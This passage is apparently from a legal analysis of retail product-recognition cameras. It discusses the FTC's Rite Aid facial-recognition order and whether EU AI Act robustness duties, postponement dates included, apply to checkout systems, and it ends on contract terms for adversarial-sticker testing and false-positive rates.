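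The main American example is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition. The FTC accused the chain of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers, and the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* records a five-year ban on the chain's use of the technology for security. The FTC acted under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*.

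Winters (2024) notes in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* that Rite Aid's employees had recorded thousands of false matches. The FTC also alleged that the company didn't track the actions staff took on false matches or make sure they used the button for reporting them. The order concerns biometric systems at one company, so it doesn't directly govern product-recognition cameras. But Section 5 of the FTC Act isn't limited to biometrics, and a retailer that ignored thousands of false product alarms and let staff accuse people over them could face a similar complaint. State laws may add further duties.

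### Whether the EU AI Act's robustness duties reach product recognition

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures against attacks that include adversarial examples. The article applies only to high-risk systems.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The main areas on that list include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The law-enforcement entries cover systems used by or for the authorities, which excludes a shop's own checkout camera. Identifying groceries to price them or check a scan doesn't meet either condition, so Article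 15 very probably doesn't apply to ordinary product recognition.

Added functions could change the answer. A system that also recognises faces needs its own assessment, and so does one that uses alarm records to rate employees, since employment is a listed area. The Commission's May 2026 guidelines give examples but don't settle such cases, and a web search found no final version. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

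The duties don't apply yet, even for high-risk systems. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) explains that Article 55 of the Act contains separate robustness and cybersecurity provisions for general-purpose models. If a shop's product recogniser uses a large vision-language model, any duties under that article fall on the company that supplies the model. They don't require anyone to test whether a sticker can make the shop's own till identify wine as milk. A retailer that wants this test will usually have to write it into the contract, along with the false positive rate it will accept and the number of normal items the vendor must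 use to demonstrate that rate.
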